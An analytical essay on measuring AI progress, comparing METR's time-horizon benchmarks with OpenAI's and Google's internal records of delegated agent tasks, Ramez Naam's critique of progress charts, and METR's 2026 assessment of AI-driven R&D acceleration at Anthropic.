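Passing a benchmark's tests is easier than satisfying the people who run a project. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR reports that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If a model passes the tests on 80% of issues and maintainers would merge half of those fixes, its success rate falls to 40%. In the time-horizon formula with β = 1, making the issues six times as long would cause the same drop, which amounts to a delay of about nine months at the current rate of progress. However, some of the rejected fixes may have needed only small changes, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would.

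METR's trial in early 2025 instead measured how long tasks took. Experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a February update in which newer models appear to speed developers up. The true speedup is probably larger than in the raw data, because some developers stayed out of the follow-up study, or kept tasks out of it, when they expected AI to help a lot. Many developers also ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on a single task a less clear measure of how much AI had helped.

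### OpenAI's records of delegated research

AI companies can see what their own staff ask agents to do and how it turns out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) uses such records from its research organisation. Its main result, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that between March and October, agents' success rate without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

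METR's formula, applied to those figures, gives a rough 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This assumes that tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale. The horizon doubled every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months on METR's own tasks. The horizons themselves differ much more, since METR's 27 hours for the best public models is about 12 times the October figure.

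Success also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks watching training runs for problems and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

OpenAI described its method in an earlier report, in September, and has since updated it. In the September version, an AI agent acted as a classifier and judged whether each task had succeeded, using tasks for which it could find the actual outcome. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Both steps could distort the results:

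- Estimated times can be far off, as they were for the easiest SWE-bench issues. If OpenAI's estimates are too low in the same way, its agents' time horizons are longer than they look.
- Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably flatters the agents, because results that are hard to judge are more likely to come from messy work.

Counting only successes without intervention makes agents look less useful than they are. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Some interventions correct an agent's mistake, but others may just supply a detail the researcher forgot to mention. Models rarely need that kind of help on METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions.

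Human help also explains how these success rates can be consistent with OpenAI's announcement, in the September report, that it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working on well-defined tasks under human direction.

### Whether the agents improved or the requests changed

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure agent improvement alone. For example, suppose agents' success rates stayed fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve writing serving code. If monitoring grew from none of the delegated work in March to 39% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

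A shift that extreme is unlikely, but the September report describes a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs and technical help. But researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If they also became more ambitious about tasks of a given length, the success rates would understate the agents' progress. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to run old and new agents on the same sample of past requests.

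Other evidence in the two reports suggests that agents became more useful, but mainly for carrying out research that people had planned. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, and attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal part of agents' output. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

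An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes describing a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, the researcher spends 112 minutes on average instead of 180. If describing and checking take an hour, the average rises to 157 minutes and most of the benefit disappears. This may be why researchers value agents that often fail. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

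### Naam's critique of the time-horizon charts

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues that company records like these contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data together with comparable figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark side of the comparison relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Naam converts ECI scores into the time horizons that METR would be expected to find, and also looks at *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. The comparisons are for 80% success:

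| Benchmark-based estimate or forecast | Multiple of OpenAI's internal time horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two ratios gives internal 80% time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Because the results are similar, a quirk in one company's data is less likely to explain the gap, though both companies' records could share the same biases.

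Naam also thinks the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark as a success or failure, while real work is messier. If so, AI's time horizon is shorter on real work than on benchmarks and also grows more slowly, which is the worst case for applying METR's results to real work.

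### How well the critique holds up

Naam lists three objections: ECI may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible.

The first objection weakens the largest ratios but not the 33-fold one. METR's longest 50% time horizon for a public model is 27 hours. Since 80% time horizons in METR's original paper were four to six times shorter, that suggests about 4.5 to 7 hours at 80% success. The ECI estimate is far higher, at 26.7 hours, so the 133-fold and 177-fold ratios may largely reflect a conversion from ECI that gives longer time horizons than METR's measurements do. The 33-fold ratio implies a benchmark time horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model, which agrees fairly well with METR's measurements.

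A lead for Anthropic could also explain part of the ratios in the last row, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's internal results with the best models from any company. It can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios, which compare each company's internal results with its own model. Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI, so its agents' success rates could be much higher or about the same. It does report that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when a person gives it only a general request and oversees the work, while Claude does most of the task itself. The 26% figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it measures Claude's share of the work, not how often Claude succeeds on tasks of a given length.

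Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the measured 80% time horizon. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug in the wrong program, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, agents have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. In the formula with β = 1, this reduces the 80% time horizon to a quarter of its length, but shortens the 50% time horizon by only 30%. If the share of impossible tasks stays constant, both time horizons still grow at the same rate. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap, but not why it would widen.

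The widening depends heavily on the choice of 80% success. The rough fit that gave a doubling every five months at 50% success puts the 80% time horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so it hardly grew. These estimates are risky extrapolations from tasks of two hours or more, and small changes in the success rates would shift them a lot, but they are close to Naam's 12 minutes. Agents may have improved quickly on long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones for reasons that have little to do with length, such as unclear requests. Naam's slower trend is the better guide for work that needs high reliability, while the 50% trend, which looks much closer to METR's, matters more for work where failures do little harm.

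Context could explain much of the remaining gap. METR's human times are those of outsiders, and in its small experiment with its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI's September report refers only to "the estimated time a human would take". If that means one of OpenAI's own researchers, a two-hour task in its records might take an outsider 10 to 36 hours. Adjusting for this would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI to 1.8- to 6.6-fold. It would also reduce the 41-fold gap at Google to 2.3- to 8.2-fold, if Google's hours are those of insiders too. At 50% success, the adjustment could account for the whole gap, because METR's 27 outsider hours would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 insider hours, a range that includes the rough estimate of 2.2 hours from OpenAI's records.

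This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because METR's experiment was very small and covered only short issues. If OpenAI's estimates are for a skilled outsider, context explains none of the gap. Even if the explanation is right, Naam still has a point, because a manager deciding what to delegate cares how long the work would take the team's own staff. By that measure, agents' time horizons are much shorter than METR's headline figures.

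### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence from Anthropic makes AI look much more useful in real research. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

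METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

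AI that helped only with tidy, benchmark-like tasks would be unlikely to double the pace of progress at a company whose researchers have to choose directions and interpret unclear results. This is the best reason to doubt that Naam's ratios show how little AI can contribute. However, METR measured the acceleration in benchmark scores, and progress on messy tasks may not speed up as much as progress on well-specified ones. There was also no comparison group of researchers working without AI.

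Outsiders can't examine most of the case for METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would also have preferred fewer redactions, but reads the report as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

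*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, argues that OpenAI's records should lower confidence in METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding agents at OpenAI had risen about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The post reasons that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a large effect too, because its models aren't far behind. The comparison is reasonable, but the number of experiments is a weak measure of progress. Experiments need computing power as well as code, so their number can level off while researchers get better at choosing and analysing them.

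METR's estimate is also compatible with the short internal time horizons that Naam emphasises. Researchers can run several agents at once, discard failures and step in when an agent gets stuck. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. With that much cheap labour and people to direct it, AI could speed up research considerably even if it can't finish most day-long projects alone.
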